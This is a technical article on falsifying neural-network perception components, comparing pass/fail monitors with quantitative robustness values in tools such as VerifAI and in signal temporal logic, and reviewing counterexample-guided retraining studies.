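# Boolean and Quantitative Specification Satisfaction in the Falsification of Neural-Network Perception Components

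## What it means to falsify a perception component

A perception component is the part of a system that turns sensor data into information the rest of the system can use, such as a label for an image, boxes around the cars in it, the distance to the nearest obstacle, or a description in words. In self-driving cars, drones and planetary rovers, this component is often a neural network, a function whose many numerical parameters are learned from examples. Falsification is the search for an input that makes the component, or the system that contains it, violate a requirement. The method comes from work on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls machinery over time, as in aircraft collision avoidance or automatic braking. Researchers later applied it to systems that contain neural networks.

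The requirement, called a specification, has to be precise enough for a program to check. A counterexample is an input that violates the specification, or the run that input produces. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) states the task as finding $x$ such that $f(x) \notin \psi$, where $x$ is whatever the tester can vary, $f(x)$ is the resulting outcome, and $\psi$ is the set of acceptable outcomes.

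The obvious specification for an image classifier is that its label should match the ground truth, the correct answer for that image, but this can be checked only one image at a time, and only when somebody knows the answer. Nobody has a formula that picks out all images of pedestrians, and such a formula would make the network largely unnecessary. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, raise this problem for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. They consider formal specifications for such components hard to write and in some cases perhaps impossible.

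### Falsification, verification and test-set accuracy

Verification aims at a proof. Let $f$ now be the network, $X$ a set of admissible inputs and $\psi$ a property of the output. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, set it out, the verifier has to decide whether

$$\forall x \in X:\ \psi(f(x)).$$

In practice, a verifier checks whether some input $x$ in $X$ violates the property $\psi$. If it can prove that no such $x$ exists, the property holds for every input in $X$, including those nobody has tested. Researchers most often study local robustness, which means that every image within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a correctly classified image gets the same label as that image.

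A falsifier looks for the same violating $x$ but does not try to prove that none exists. It tries inputs until it finds a counterexample or runs out of budget. A single counterexample refutes a claim about all inputs. If the falsifier finds none, nothing follows about the inputs it did not try, so Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, say that falsification gives no guarantee of correctness. Corso and colleagues allow that confidence in a system grows as more sampling finds no failure, though this confidence is still not a proof.

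Proof is not always practical, mostly because of the computation it requires. For networks built from ReLU units (the common kind of artificial neuron that outputs zero for any negative input), deciding local robustness is NP-complete, so a verifier that must always reach a definite answer may need time exponential in the size of the problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows how far proofs now reach. The main object-detection benchmark uses a cut-down version of the detector YOLOv2, with a much smaller network at its core and input images of 52 by 52 pixels. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers, and the proofs cover changes of at most 1/255 per pixel value, one step on the usual brightness scale. Another benchmark covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.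 Larger networks are also included, among them an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though in only 18 test cases. Even on one network for images of 32 by 32 pixels, the leading verifier failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 14% of 10,000 properties.

Most of these vision proofs cover only small changes to one particular image. One benchmark connects an image generator to the network, so the proof covers the distance to a vehicle and four noise values instead of pixels, but still only within small ranges. A tester who wants to know whether a full-size detector misses cars at dusk will usually have to search for such failures.

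Test-set accuracy measures something different again, the share of a fixed, previously chosen set of images that the network gets right. This average can be high even when failures are concentrated in a small region of the input space. For example, *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018) trained squeezeDet, an object detector for driving, on 1,500 synthetic road images. The network scored about 0.98 on both accuracy measures on 750 test images from the same image generator. Yet the researchers could generate sets of counterexamples as large as the whole test set, on which accuracy dropped. The drop is expected because they selected those images for their errors, but the 0.98 score gave no indication of how many such images could be found.

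The failure probability of a perception component is the chance that an input drawn from the expected operating conditions violates the specification. Test-set accuracy gives a close estimate of this probability if the test images resemble those conditions. The share of failures in a falsification run may differ greatly from it, because a good search concentrates on inputs that cause failures.

### The falsification loop

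*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced a toolkit that runs such searches for systems that include machine-learning components. The toolkit, VerifAI, has four parts: a description of the scenes to search, a set of samplers that pick scenes, a monitor that evaluates results, and an error table that stores counterexamples. The user supplies the simulator, a separate program that exchanges messages with VerifAI over a network connection. VerifAI sends the simulator a configuration, gets back a record of what happened, and needs no access to its internals.

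In one of the case studies, a test car approaches a broken-down car that blocks the road behind some traffic cones. A neural network uses the camera image to estimate the test car's distance to the cones. When the estimate falls below 15 metres, the test car starts to change lanes.

1. The sampler chooses a point in the semantic feature space. This is the space of parameters from which the simulator builds a scene: here the positions and orientations of the cars and cones, the colour of the broken-down car, the test car's cruising speed and its reaction time. The tester has set a range for each parameter beforehand, and one value for each of them makes one point.
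2. The simulator builds the scene and draws what the camera would see. For a test of single images, one picture is enough.
3. The network processes the picture. In a driving test its output goes on to the controller, the controller moves the car, and the next picture depends on where the car now is, so this step and the drawing repeat until the run ends.
4. The monitor evaluates the specification on the result, which may be a single label or the record of a whole drive. It returns either a verdict or a number.
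5. VerifAI writes the point into the error table if the specification failed, and the sampler picks the next point.

A passive sampler, such as a plain random sampler, ignores the monitor's results, so the monitor is optional and only records how each test went. An active sampler uses the results so far to decide where to sample next, so it cannot work without a monitor, as VerifAI's *Basic Usage* explains. The loop ends after a set number of tests or a set time.

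In the cones scenario, active sampling found a scene in which the broken-down car was orange. The network failed to detect the cones in front of that car, and the test car began its lane change too late and crashed into it.

### Why testers search scenes and not pixels

The search could run over images directly. Much of the literature on adversarial examples does something like this, changing pixel values slightly until the network errs. The problem is partly the number of values to search. Even the 52-by-52 colour images of the verification benchmark contain 8,112 numbers each, and nearly all combinations of those numbers look like static. A rendered road scene with two cars needs perhaps a dozen parameters, and every combination of them produces a picture of a road.

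Scene parameters also provide the ground truth. Dreossi and colleagues show a rendered picture in which the network detected one car where there were two. Nobody had to label that picture, because the renderer had placed both cars. A counterexample described by its scene is also easier to understand and act on than a list of altered pixel values. If the network fails on "cones in front of an orange car", for instance, an engineer can collect more pictures of that kind.

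A failure found by altering an image may be one that could never happen. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) object in *SeFaR* that pixel-level changes may not correspond to any meaningful change in the scene. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) studies networks that draw road maps from camera images. In that study, two vision-language models rated 80–84% of the semantically altered driving images as realistic, against 28–52% of the images with pixel-level perturbations and 96–98% of the untouched ones. These models are themselves neural networks, and the altered images came from a generative image model, not from a simulator with named parameters, so the figures support the general point more than the particular method.

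A search over scenes can find only what the scene parameters can express. If the simulator has no setting for dust, no amount of sampling will produce a dust storm. Mozumder and colleagues criticize simulator-based testing for this limitation and instead use an image generator that follows text instructions. They found that a dust storm, which was absent from their data, made a network miss large rocks in pictures of Mars. However, their method relies on each edit leaving the relevant parts of the scene unchanged, an assumption that isn't needed when a renderer provides the ground truth.

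### A verdict or a number

The monitor's result can take two quite different forms, and two examples in VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies* show them side by side.

In the lane-keeping example, a simulated car has to stay in its lane. The search varies the car's initial sideways position, its angle and its cruising speed. After each run, the monitor returns a robustness value, ρ, which is positive if the car satisfied the specification and negative if it violated it. The size of ρ measures how far the run was from the boundary between satisfaction and violation. Runs with ρ at 0.1 and at 2 both pass, but the run at 0.1 came much closer to failing.

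The car-image example tests a neural network on rendered road pictures. The search varies which of 37 backgrounds is used, the number of cars, the type and position of each car, and the picture's brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness. The tutorial again calls the result ρ, but now it is True if the network classifies the image correctly and False otherwise. This is called boolean, or qualitative, satisfaction. The search receives the same value for every correct classification, whether the network was nearly certain or close to giving a different answer.

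A neural-network classifier normally computes a score for every class before it outputs a label, so a monitor could return the margin instead of just pass or fail. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is a graded value, meaning a real-valued score of a test result. The sign of a robustness value shows whether the specification is satisfied, but this is not true of every graded value, so the tester may also have to choose a violation threshold, below which a result counts as a failure.

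(The word "robustness" causes some trouble here. A network that is locally robust keeps its answer when the input changes a little, and the natural measure of that is the perturbation distance, the size of the smallest input change that makes the model err. The robustness value ρ measures how far an outcome lies from violating a specification. It involves no change to the input.)

The two examples also differ in what they specify. The car-image specification applies to the component and compares the network's output with the ground truth. The lane-keeping specification applies to the behaviour of the whole car, and that example has no neural network. A system-level specification like this never refers to a network's outputs, even when the system contains a network. Seshia and colleagues recommend such specifications because they avoid the need to define correct perception. Their example requires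 a vehicle to keep a minimum distance from any object while it moves. The cones scenario also uses a system-level specification, with a neural network inside the controller and a numerical ρ computed from how the car drove. A violation there may have another cause, such as the car reacting too slowly, and the network can make an error without causing a violation.

A tester choosing between a Boolean verdict and a quantitative score needs to know what each means for a perception component, how much each helps the search find the next failure, and what the tester can conclude from each about how often the component fails and whether those failures endanger the system.

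## Pass/fail specifications and what they leave out

For Boolean satisfaction, the monitor needs a test that returns True or False given the network's output and, usually, the ground truth. The test differs for each kind of output, and nearly every version requires somebody to choose a number or make a judgement.

### Labels, counts, boxes and estimates

For an image classifier, the monitor checks whether the predicted label equals the true one, $\hat{y} = y$. For a component that counts objects, it checks whether the predicted count equals the true count. The network that detected one car where the renderer had placed two fails this test. But a detector that misses a parked van and mistakes a bush for a vehicle passes, because its count is still correct.

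Comparing boxes is stricter. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box $\hat{B}$ and the true box $B$ share, divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|\hat{B} \cap B|}{|\hat{B} \cup B|}$$

*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* counts a car as detected if IoU is above 0.5. A predicted box of the right size can be off to one side by almost a third of its width and still pass.

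A picture with several cars needs a further rule to turn the box results into a pass or fail for the whole picture. The same paper computes precision (the share of predicted boxes that match a real car) and recall (the share of real cars that the detector found), and calls the picture misclassified if either is below 0.75. Each picture contains one, two or three cars, so missing even one fails the picture, because recall is then at most 2/3. If the detector finds every real car but adds one that isn't there, the picture fails with one or two real cars but passes with three, because three correct boxes out of four give a precision of exactly 0.75. This difference, which probably nobody wanted, comes from applying a round number to small counts.

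For a numerical estimate, such as a distance, the test is $|\hat{d} - d| \le \tau$, and the tolerance $\tau$ is at least explicit. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (Humeniuk, Ben Braiek et al., 2024) tests robot arms that use a camera to pick up boxes and place them on a pallet. It calls a failed test "soft" if the network's prediction was inaccurate, and "hard" if the prediction was acceptable but the arm failed anyway. Sorting failures this way requires a limit on acceptable error, and a different limit would move some tests from one group to the other.

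### Outputs that should stay the same

A tester without ground truth can compare two outputs of the same network. The tester groups inputs that ought to get the same answer and requires $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$ for any two inputs in a group. Seshia, Desai and colleagues call this requirement semantic invariance in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*. For instance, a network that reports whether a picture contains a car should give the same answer after the car moves or changes size.

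Many simulators of planetary surfaces produce pictures but no terrain labels, so Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, needed a substitute for the labels. One of their methods checks whether a network's answers stay consistent when the picture is flipped. A network can pass this check and still be wrong, for example by overlooking the same rock in both versions. Someone also has to decide which transformations should leave the correct answer unchanged. Mirroring changes nothing important in a picture of Martian rocks, but in a road scene it reverses the correct answer to "is the car to the left of the lorry?"

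The survey by Seshia and colleagues lists invariance as one of ten kinds of specification for neural networks. It also distinguishes trace properties, which a single run can violate, from hyperproperties, which a monitor can check only by looking at several runs together.

| Kind of specification | What it requires | Can one run show a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| System-level | The whole system behaves correctly, e.g. keeps its distance | Usually |
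| Input-output robustness | Small input changes leave the output alone | Yes for one fixed input, no for all inputs |
| Input-output relation | Inputs that meet condition P give outputs that meet condition Q | Yes |
| Semantic invariance | Equivalent inputs get the same output | No, it takes a pair |
| Monotonicity | A higher input never gets a lower output, e.g. income and loan approval | No, it takes a pair |
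| Fairness | Sensitive attributes do not sway the output | No, and it usually involves probabilities |
| Distributional assumptions | Inputs come from a stated distribution | No |
| Coverage | The tests exercise chosen parts or conditions | Sometimes |
| Temporal | Behaviour over time follows a rule | Yes |
| Learning algorithm | The training procedure or its code is correct | Usually |

The equal-label test is an input-output relation, and a single picture can violate it. Each test of invariance needs two pictures, and the monitor has to receive both outputs. A requirement such as "at most 1% of pictures get the wrong label" has no counterexample in the usual sense, since no single picture can violate it.

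### When the ground truth is in doubt

Tests that compare an output with the truth assume that there is one correct answer and that the tester knows it, but some images have no single correct answer. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an image $x$ truly ambiguous if $P(c \mid x) > 0$ for more than one class $c$, where $P(c \mid x)$ is the true probability that $x$ belongs to class $c$. If a scrawled digit could equally well be a 4 or a 9 and its stored label is 4, the monitor counts the answer 9 as a violation, although even a perfect reader would have to guess.

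An ambiguous image differs from a mislabelled image, whose stored label is wrong, from an invalid image, which belongs to no class, and from an image that is hard for a particular network to classify. From a standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits, Weiss and colleagues took the 300 images on which a classifier was most uncertain and judged only 18 of them to be possibly ambiguous. Many of the others were clear pictures of one digit, so a tester can't find the ambiguous images just by looking for uncertain outputs.

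A more permissive monitor could accept every label with $P(c \mid x) > 0$. But someone would have to estimate these probabilities, and would want a cut-off above zero, because otherwise the monitor would accept the label 9 even when there was only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the writer meant a 9.

Doubtful labels are a bigger problem in falsification than in ordinary testing, because the search looks for failures and the monitor reports one whenever the network is right but the stored label is wrong. Qi and Wang (2026) measured this in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* on a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images in words. They generated millions of pairs of yes/no questions from existing image annotations and kept the pairs that the model got wrong. One author inspected 100 of these failures. Only 45 were clear errors by the model. In 37 the stored label was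 wrong, and 18 were ambiguous. Among pairs sampled regardless of whether the model failed, the author's answers disagreed with the stored labels only 17% of the time.

The problem may get worse as networks improve, since there are fewer real errors to find. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites an earlier human assessment by Riccio and Tonella, in which artificial inputs that caused errors were more likely to be invalid when the network under test was good. For *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), researchers therefore had several people judge whether each generated image was recognisable and still showed the expected class.

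A renderer avoids most of these problems, but it records a car's exact position even when another car hides it completely. No network could fairly be expected to find that car. The image generator in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* checks that its cars are visible, but any such check also needs a threshold for how much of a car must show.

### Two monitors and one setting

VerifAI's *Basic Usage* contains two similar-looking Boolean monitors. One checks whether a network's label matches the true label (`yTrue == yPred`), and the other checks whether the distance between two simulated objects exceeds 1 at the end of a run (`dist > 1`).

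In the distance example, the comparison discards the distance the simulator measured, which might be 1.2 metres or 40. Using `dist - 1` instead would preserve this information. Those two runs would score 0.2 and 39, and a run that ended with the objects 0.4 metres apart would score −0.6. VerifAI's *Multi-Objective Falsification* documents a monitor of this kind. For each other vehicle, it takes the smallest distance to the test car during the run, subtracts the required 5 metres and returns the result as ρ.

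(Keeping the number doesn't help if the monitor measures the wrong thing. In the `dist > 1` example, one object crosses the other's path. If both keep their starting velocities, and the test object moves at 10 metres per second, they collide after half a second. But the monitor looks only at the final distance, after two seconds, and by then they are at least 15 metres apart at every speed the example allows. It is only there to show the syntax, but both `dist > 1` and `dist - 1` would pass every run, including the collision. The 5-metre monitor avoids this by using the minimum.)

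The check `yTrue == yPred` is not computed from a graded value. If the program stores "cyclist" as 3 and "lorry" as 7, the difference of 4 is meaningless because the numbering is arbitrary. The monitor is named `confidence_spec` in the code, but it doesn't use the network's confidence. To get a graded value, a tester has to record the network's scores as well as its label, and then decide how to combine them.

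The setting `fal_thres` determines which results VerifAI treats as failures. The documentation describes it as the "monitor return value below which a sample is considered a violation", and the example sets it to 0.5. Python treats True as 1 and False as 0 in a comparison, so 0.5 separates them, whereas with a threshold of 0, False would equal the threshold rather than fall below it.

With a quantitative monitor, the same setting changes the specification. A run with ρ = 0.3 satisfies the requirement but would count as a violation because 0.3 is below 0.5. In the 5-metre example, a car that never came closer than 5.3 metres would go into the error table, and the requirement would in effect be 5.5 metres. A tester might want such a buffer but should choose it deliberately, and otherwise the right threshold for a robustness value is 0. It is easy to use 0.5 by mistake because the documentation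 passes the same settings to a falsifier for temporal-logic specifications, and Dreossi and colleagues explain that VerifAI supports both Boolean and quantitative results for these.

A monitor can also return both a pass/fail verdict and a score. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, wrote programs that check whether a generated picture follows its instructions. Their test for "left of" measures the distance $\delta$ by which one group of shapes lies to the left of another, and the picture passes if $\delta \ge m$ for a fixed margin $m$. The test also returns a score, $\delta / m$, cut off at 0 and 1. This score separates near misses from bad failures, but every passing picture gets exactly 1, so it can't show which passes were close.

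### What a verdict offers and what it drops

Once the tester has fixed the thresholds, a verdict such as "the label was wrong" means the same for every classifier, so the tester can run two networks on the same scenes and count the failures of each. The networks' scores, however, may not be comparable. If one network's scores are all ten times as large as another's, its margins are too, even though the two always give the same label. A verdict also requires only the final output, which may be all the tester can get from a model that runs on somebody else's servers.

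Pass/fail specifications most obviously leave out how close a result was to the pass/fail boundary. Qi and Wang collected their failures using one instruction about how to answer, then retested the model on 1,500 of the failed pairs with a slightly different instruction. The model got 10% of them right. On those pairs, it had originally preferred the wrong answer only weakly, typically by about 62% to 38%. A pass/fail record counts these errors the same as ones where the model was almost certain.

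Severity disappears as well. With a tolerance of 2 metres, a distance estimate that is 3 metres off fails in the same way as one that is 30 metres off. So does the direction of the error. In the cones scenario, the car changes lanes when the estimated distance falls below 15 metres. If the network's estimates are 5 metres too high, the car starts its lane change only 10 metres from the cones. If they are 5 metres too low, it starts at 20 metres, which is probably harmless. The test $|\hat{d} - d| \le 2$ returns False in both cases. (Returning $|\hat{d} - d|$ itself would not help here, because the absolute value has already removed the direction.)

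### Retraining on counterexamples

Choosing images to retrain a network doesn't require any of this missing information. The verdict is used only to select which images to add, and the learning algorithm itself compares the network's output with the correct answer during training.

*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* is the early demonstration. Starting from the squeezeDet network trained on 1,500 pictures, the researchers searched the image generator's output for misclassified pictures with four samplers:

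- uniform random sampling;
- the Halton sequence, which spreads its points more evenly than chance does;
- cross-entropy sampling, which adjusts the distribution it draws from as it goes;
- random sampling with a minimum difference between any two pictures.

Each sampler produced 1,500 counterexamples. Half went into the training set and half became a test set. For comparison, the researchers also tried conventional augmentation, cropping, flipping and blurring half of the original pictures. These are the results on a test set that mixes counterexamples from all four samplers:

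| Added to the training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.641 | 0.763 |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred pictures | 0.699 | 0.814 |
| Counterexamples, uniform random | 0.770 | 0.882 |
| Counterexamples, Halton | 0.798 | 0.883 |
| Counterexamples, cross-entropy | 0.784 | 0.787 |
| Counterexamples, random with minimum difference | 0.767 | 0.882 |

The researchers repeated the cycle with random sampling, each time searching for failures of the best retrained network. On the original test set, where the first network had scored about 0.98, the best network after three rounds scored 0.997 on both measures. Finding counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and the researchers gave up on the fourth after more than 50. They treat this growing difficulty as an informal measure of assurance, which applies at most to pictures that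 this generator can produce.

The experiment can't separate the benefit of training on failures from the benefit of training on new pictures. Counterexamples are new pictures as well as failures, conventional augmentation only modifies existing pictures, and the experiment never added 750 new pictures chosen without regard to failure.

### Finding patterns in the error table

An error table has one row for each counterexample and one column for each feature of the scene. Some features are parameters that the sampler set, such as brightness. Others are descriptions that the user supplies, such as "forest" or "white car". Ordered features, such as brightness or position, need different methods of analysis from unordered ones, such as car model.

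For unordered features, the analysis looks for the combinations that occur most often. Among 500 counterexamples in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, 13 showed a forest road with one white car facing away from the camera and the other cars facing towards it. The researchers conclude that the model "does not detect white cars driving away from us in forest roads". Thirteen pictures are weak support for this conclusion, because the same combination might be just as common among the pictures that the network got right, and a table of failures alone can't rule this out. VerifAI can save the passing samples too, though its documented example turns this off.

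For ordered features, the researchers use principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the counterexamples vary most. A large weight on a feature means the failures are spread widely along it. They first call such a feature a "don't care", which is reasonable because the network fails whatever the feature's value. They then report large weights for the first car's sideways position (0.74), brightness (0.45) and contrast (0.44), and conclude that the network is sensitive to these features. The two readings contradict each other, so the weights are poor evidence of what causes the failures.

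The table was still useful for finding more failures. Restricting the search to the car models and backgrounds that recurred most produced 329 misclassified pictures in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for plain random sampling and 287 for Halton sampling. Retraining on 250 pictures chosen using the table gave a precision of 0.766 and a recall of 0.881 on the mixed test set, about the same as retraining on 750 random counterexamples.

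### Newer evidence on retraining

Later work supports the idea in more realistic settings. In two industrial applications, Humeniuk and colleagues found that 31% of their generated tests made the robot arm fail. Fine-tuning the vision network on synthetic images from those tests fixed 99% of the failures, and the rest led them to flaws in the application's design. Attaoui and Pastore found that the flipping test, which uses no ground truth, selected images as useful for retraining as those found by the earlier method in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024), which uses ground truth.

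Retraining on bad labels teaches the network to be wrong. The repair procedure in *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a project on small vision-language models, keeps a wrong answer only if the ground truth is reliable. Qi and Wang measured the effect of such a filter. They had three other AI models answer each question without seeing the stored label, and kept a question pair only if the majority agreed with its stored labels. Training on these verified failures raised accuracy on ordinary question pairs labelled by a person from 87.4% to 92.4%, while training on unverified failures lowered it to 80.8%. On questions such as "is there no toaster?", where the object was absent, accuracy fell from 88% to 4%.

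They also ran the comparison missing from the 2018 experiment, training on verified pairs drawn at random, whether or not the model had failed on them. On held-out failures, the model trained on random pairs got 73.4% right, against 82.8% for the one trained on verified failures. But a simple classifier that saw only the wording of the questions got 73.2% of those same pairs right, so high scores there partly reflect quirks of phrasing. On ordinary pairs, the two models scored 92.0% and 92.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. At least for this model, reliable labels mattered much more than choosing failures, and the extra work of finding failures helped mainly on questions like the ones the model had already got wrong.

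## Robustness values in temporal logic

The 5-metre monitor computes ρ using a handwritten rule for that one requirement. With temporal logic, the tester writes the requirement as a formula, and fixed rules give both a verdict and a robustness value for any such formula.

Signal temporal logic (STL), introduced in 2004, is widely used for systems that produce physical measurements. Its formulas describe signals, which are quantities that change over time, such as a car's speed or its distance to an obstacle. The simplest formula is a predicate, an inequality $f(x) \ge 0$ on the system's state $x$ at one moment. For example, "the distance $d$ is at least 5 metres" becomes $d - 5 \ge 0$. STL combines predicates using "not", "and" and "or", and the temporal operators "always", "eventually" and "until". Each temporal operator can have a time window $[a,b]$, measured from the current moment. Without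 a window, it covers the rest of the run.

Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone (2019), in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the rules for the verdict (the Boolean semantics) and for the value (the quantitative semantics). With predicates written as above, they look like this:

| Formula | True at time $t$ when | Value ρ at time $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x) \ge 0$ | $f(x_t) \ge 0$ | $f(x_t)$ |
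| not φ | φ is false at $t$ | $-\rho(\varphi, t)$ |
| φ and ψ | both are true at $t$ | $\min(\rho(\varphi,t),\ \rho(\psi,t))$ |
| φ or ψ | at least one is true at $t$ | $\max(\rho(\varphi,t),\ \rho(\psi,t))$ |
| always$_{[a,b]}$ φ | φ is true at every $t'$ in $[t+a,\,t+b]$ | $\min_{t'} \rho(\varphi,t')$ |
| eventually$_{[a,b]}$ φ | φ is true at some $t'$ in $[t+a,\,t+b]$ | $\max_{t'} \rho(\varphi,t')$ |
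| φ until$_{[a,b]}$ ψ | ψ is true at some $t'$ in $[t+a,\,t+b]$, and φ is true from $t$ to $t'$ | $\max_{t'} \min\big(\rho(\psi,t'),\ \min_{\tau \in [t,t']} \rho(\varphi,\tau)\big)$ |

"If φ then ψ" is shorthand for "(not φ) or ψ", so its robustness value is $\max(-\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi))$. A program computes the value of a whole formula by starting with the innermost predicates and working outwards. Leung and colleagues show that, in their implementation, the amount of computation grows linearly with formula size and at most quadratically with signal length.

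Suppose a monitor records a car's distance to an obstacle once per second and gets 12, 9, 6, 5.5 and 7 metres. For "always at least 5 metres", subtracting 5 from each reading gives 7, 4, 1, 0.5 and 2, and the minimum is the robustness value, ρ = 0.5. For "eventually at least 10 metres", subtracting 10 gives 2, −1, −4, −4.5 and −3, and the maximum is the robustness value, ρ = 2, because the first reading already met the requirement.

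"Until" needs a little more work. Say the car must keep 5 metres away until it has practically stopped, meaning its speed is at most 0.2 metres per second, and its recorded speeds are 8, 6, 3, 1 and 0. The stopping predicate $0.2 - v \ge 0$ then has the values −7.8, −5.8, −2.8, −0.8 and 0.2. For each moment, the rule takes the smaller of the stopping value at that moment and the lowest distance value so far. The last moment gives the best result, min(0.2, 0.5) = 0.2, so ρ = 0.2. (This number is a speed, although the one it beat was a distance.)

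### What the sign settles

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proved the main results for metric temporal logic, an older logic related to STL. Its basic statements are names for sets of states, such as "in the left lane", rather than the inequalities used in STL. One result is that when ρ isn't zero, its sign correctly indicates whether the signal satisfies the specification.

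The rules in the table keep the sign of a formula's value consistent with its truth. A predicate with a positive value is true. A minimum is positive only when every term is, which matches "and" and "always". A maximum is positive when at least one term is, which matches "or" and "eventually". Changing the sign swaps true and false, as "not" should.

At ρ = 0 the rule gives no answer. If the distance is exactly 5 metres, "$d - 5 \ge 0$" is true and its negation is false, yet both have the value 0. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, use a stricter requirement for an emergency-braking system, that the distance is always larger than 5 metres. A run that touches 5 metres exactly violates this version, again with ρ = 0. (Their paper states that ρ is positive if and only if the formula holds, which is slightly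 too strong for this reason. It also writes predicates as $p(x) < 0$ or $p(x) \le 0$ and prints their value as $p(x)$, which would make every clearly satisfied predicate negative. The value should be $-p(x)$.)

A robustness value of exactly zero is rare when predicates use measured distances but common when they use counts. If the requirement is that a detector misses no cars and $m$ is the number missed, the natural predicate is $-m \ge 0$, and every perfect run scores exactly 0. Writing $0.5 - m \ge 0$ instead avoids exact zeros. A more general solution is to store the verdict separately from the number, as valued Booleans do (described below).

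### How far a run could move

The size of ρ also carries a guarantee. Fainekos and Pappas define the distance between two runs as the largest difference between them at any single moment:

$$\mathrm{dist}(s, s') = \sup_t\, d(s(t), s'(t)).$$

If $\rho \ne 0$ for a run $s$, then every run closer to $s$ than $|\rho|$ provably has the same verdict. In the example with ρ = 0.5, each of the five distances could be wrong by any amount less than half a metre, and the car would still have kept at least 5 metres away.

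A minimum or maximum never changes by more than the largest change among its terms, and negation changes only the sign. So if a formula has robustness value $\rho$ and every predicate's value changes by less than $|\rho|$, the formula's value also changes by less than $|\rho|$ and can't reach zero.

Robustness gives a guaranteed radius only if no predicate's value changes faster than the state does. Fainekos and Pappas ensure this by defining a predicate's value as the state's signed distance from the edge of the set where the predicate is true, positive inside the set and negative outside. The predicate $d - 5$ meets this condition. The predicate $10(d - 5)$ is true in the same states but changes ten times as fast, so the example run would score 5 even though a change of 0.6 metres is enough to cause a violation. If no predicate changes more than $L$ times as fast as the state, the guaranteed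 radius is $|\rho|/L$. STL allows any function as a predicate, so the tester has to check how fast each one can change. No such $L$ exists for "time to collision", which is distance divided by closing speed, because when the closing speed is near zero, a small change in it can change the result by an arbitrarily large amount.

The guaranteed radius can also be smaller than the true one. For example, suppose one camera covers sideways positions from −1 to 2 metres, another covers −2 to 1, and at least one of them must always cover a pedestrian, who is standing at 0. The pedestrian is 1 metre from the nearer edge of each camera's strip, so ρ = max(1, 1) = 1, but the pedestrian would have to move 2 metres to leave both strips. The numbers are from an example by Fainekos and Pappas, who therefore call ρ an estimate of the true distance to violation. They prove that the estimate is exact for satisfied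 formulas that use only "and" and "always" (with "not" applied only to basic statements), so it is exact for the 5-metre requirement.

There are three limits to what a tester can do with this guarantee.

- It covers changes to the run, not to the scene. Fainekos and Pappas point out that if small changes to the starting conditions move a system's runs by at most δ, and ρ is larger than δ, then one simulation settles the verdict for all of them. With a neural network in the loop, there is usually no such δ. A slightly darker picture might make the network miss the obstacle for a second, and the car would then drive quite differently. ρ = 0.5 doesn't mean that the scene is half a metre, or half of anything, away from a failure.
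- It covers changes in value at fixed times. If a car closing in at 10 metres per second does everything 0.2 seconds later, the new run is up to 2 metres from the old one, although the driving is the same. Donzé and Maler's *Robust satisfaction of temporal logic over real-valued signals* (2010) therefore presents measures of how far a run is from violation in time as well as in space, and *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) is devoted to the timing kind.
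- It covers only the recorded moments. If the distance can change by 3 metres per second, it could have fallen from 6 to 4.25 metres and risen to 5.5 between two of the readings in the example. With a reading every 0.3 seconds and the same minimum of 5.5, this would be impossible, because no moment would be more than 0.15 seconds from a reading and the distance could differ from that reading by at most 0.45 metres. Fainekos and Pappas derive general conditions of this kind.

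### Metres compared with probabilities

So far the formula has contained one kind of quantity. Now suppose the tester also requires the detector's confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that it reports along with each box, to stay at or above 0.6. The recorded confidences are 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.62 and 0.80, so the lowest value of this predicate is 0.02. For "always (distance at least 5 and confidence at least 0.6)", the rules give

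$$\rho = \min(0.5,\ 0.02) = 0.02.$$

The minimum of 0.5 (the distance margin in metres) and 0.02 (the confidence margin) is 0.02, so the confidence counts as closer to violation. Nothing about the car or the detector justifies this. If the program stored distances in kilometres, the margins would be 0.0005 and 0.02, and ρ would come from the distance. The scale problem is that changing the units leaves the verdict the same but changes the size of ρ and which part of the requirement it comes from.

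The difference in scale between distance and confidence also worsens masking, where a term changes without affecting ρ because a minimum depends only on its lowest term. In the example, the car's closest approach could shrink from 5.5 metres to 5.03 and ρ would still be 0.02. The confidence predicate's robustness is at most 0.4, even with perfect confidence, so changes in distance can't guide a falsifier using this formula until the car is within 40 centimetres of the limit.

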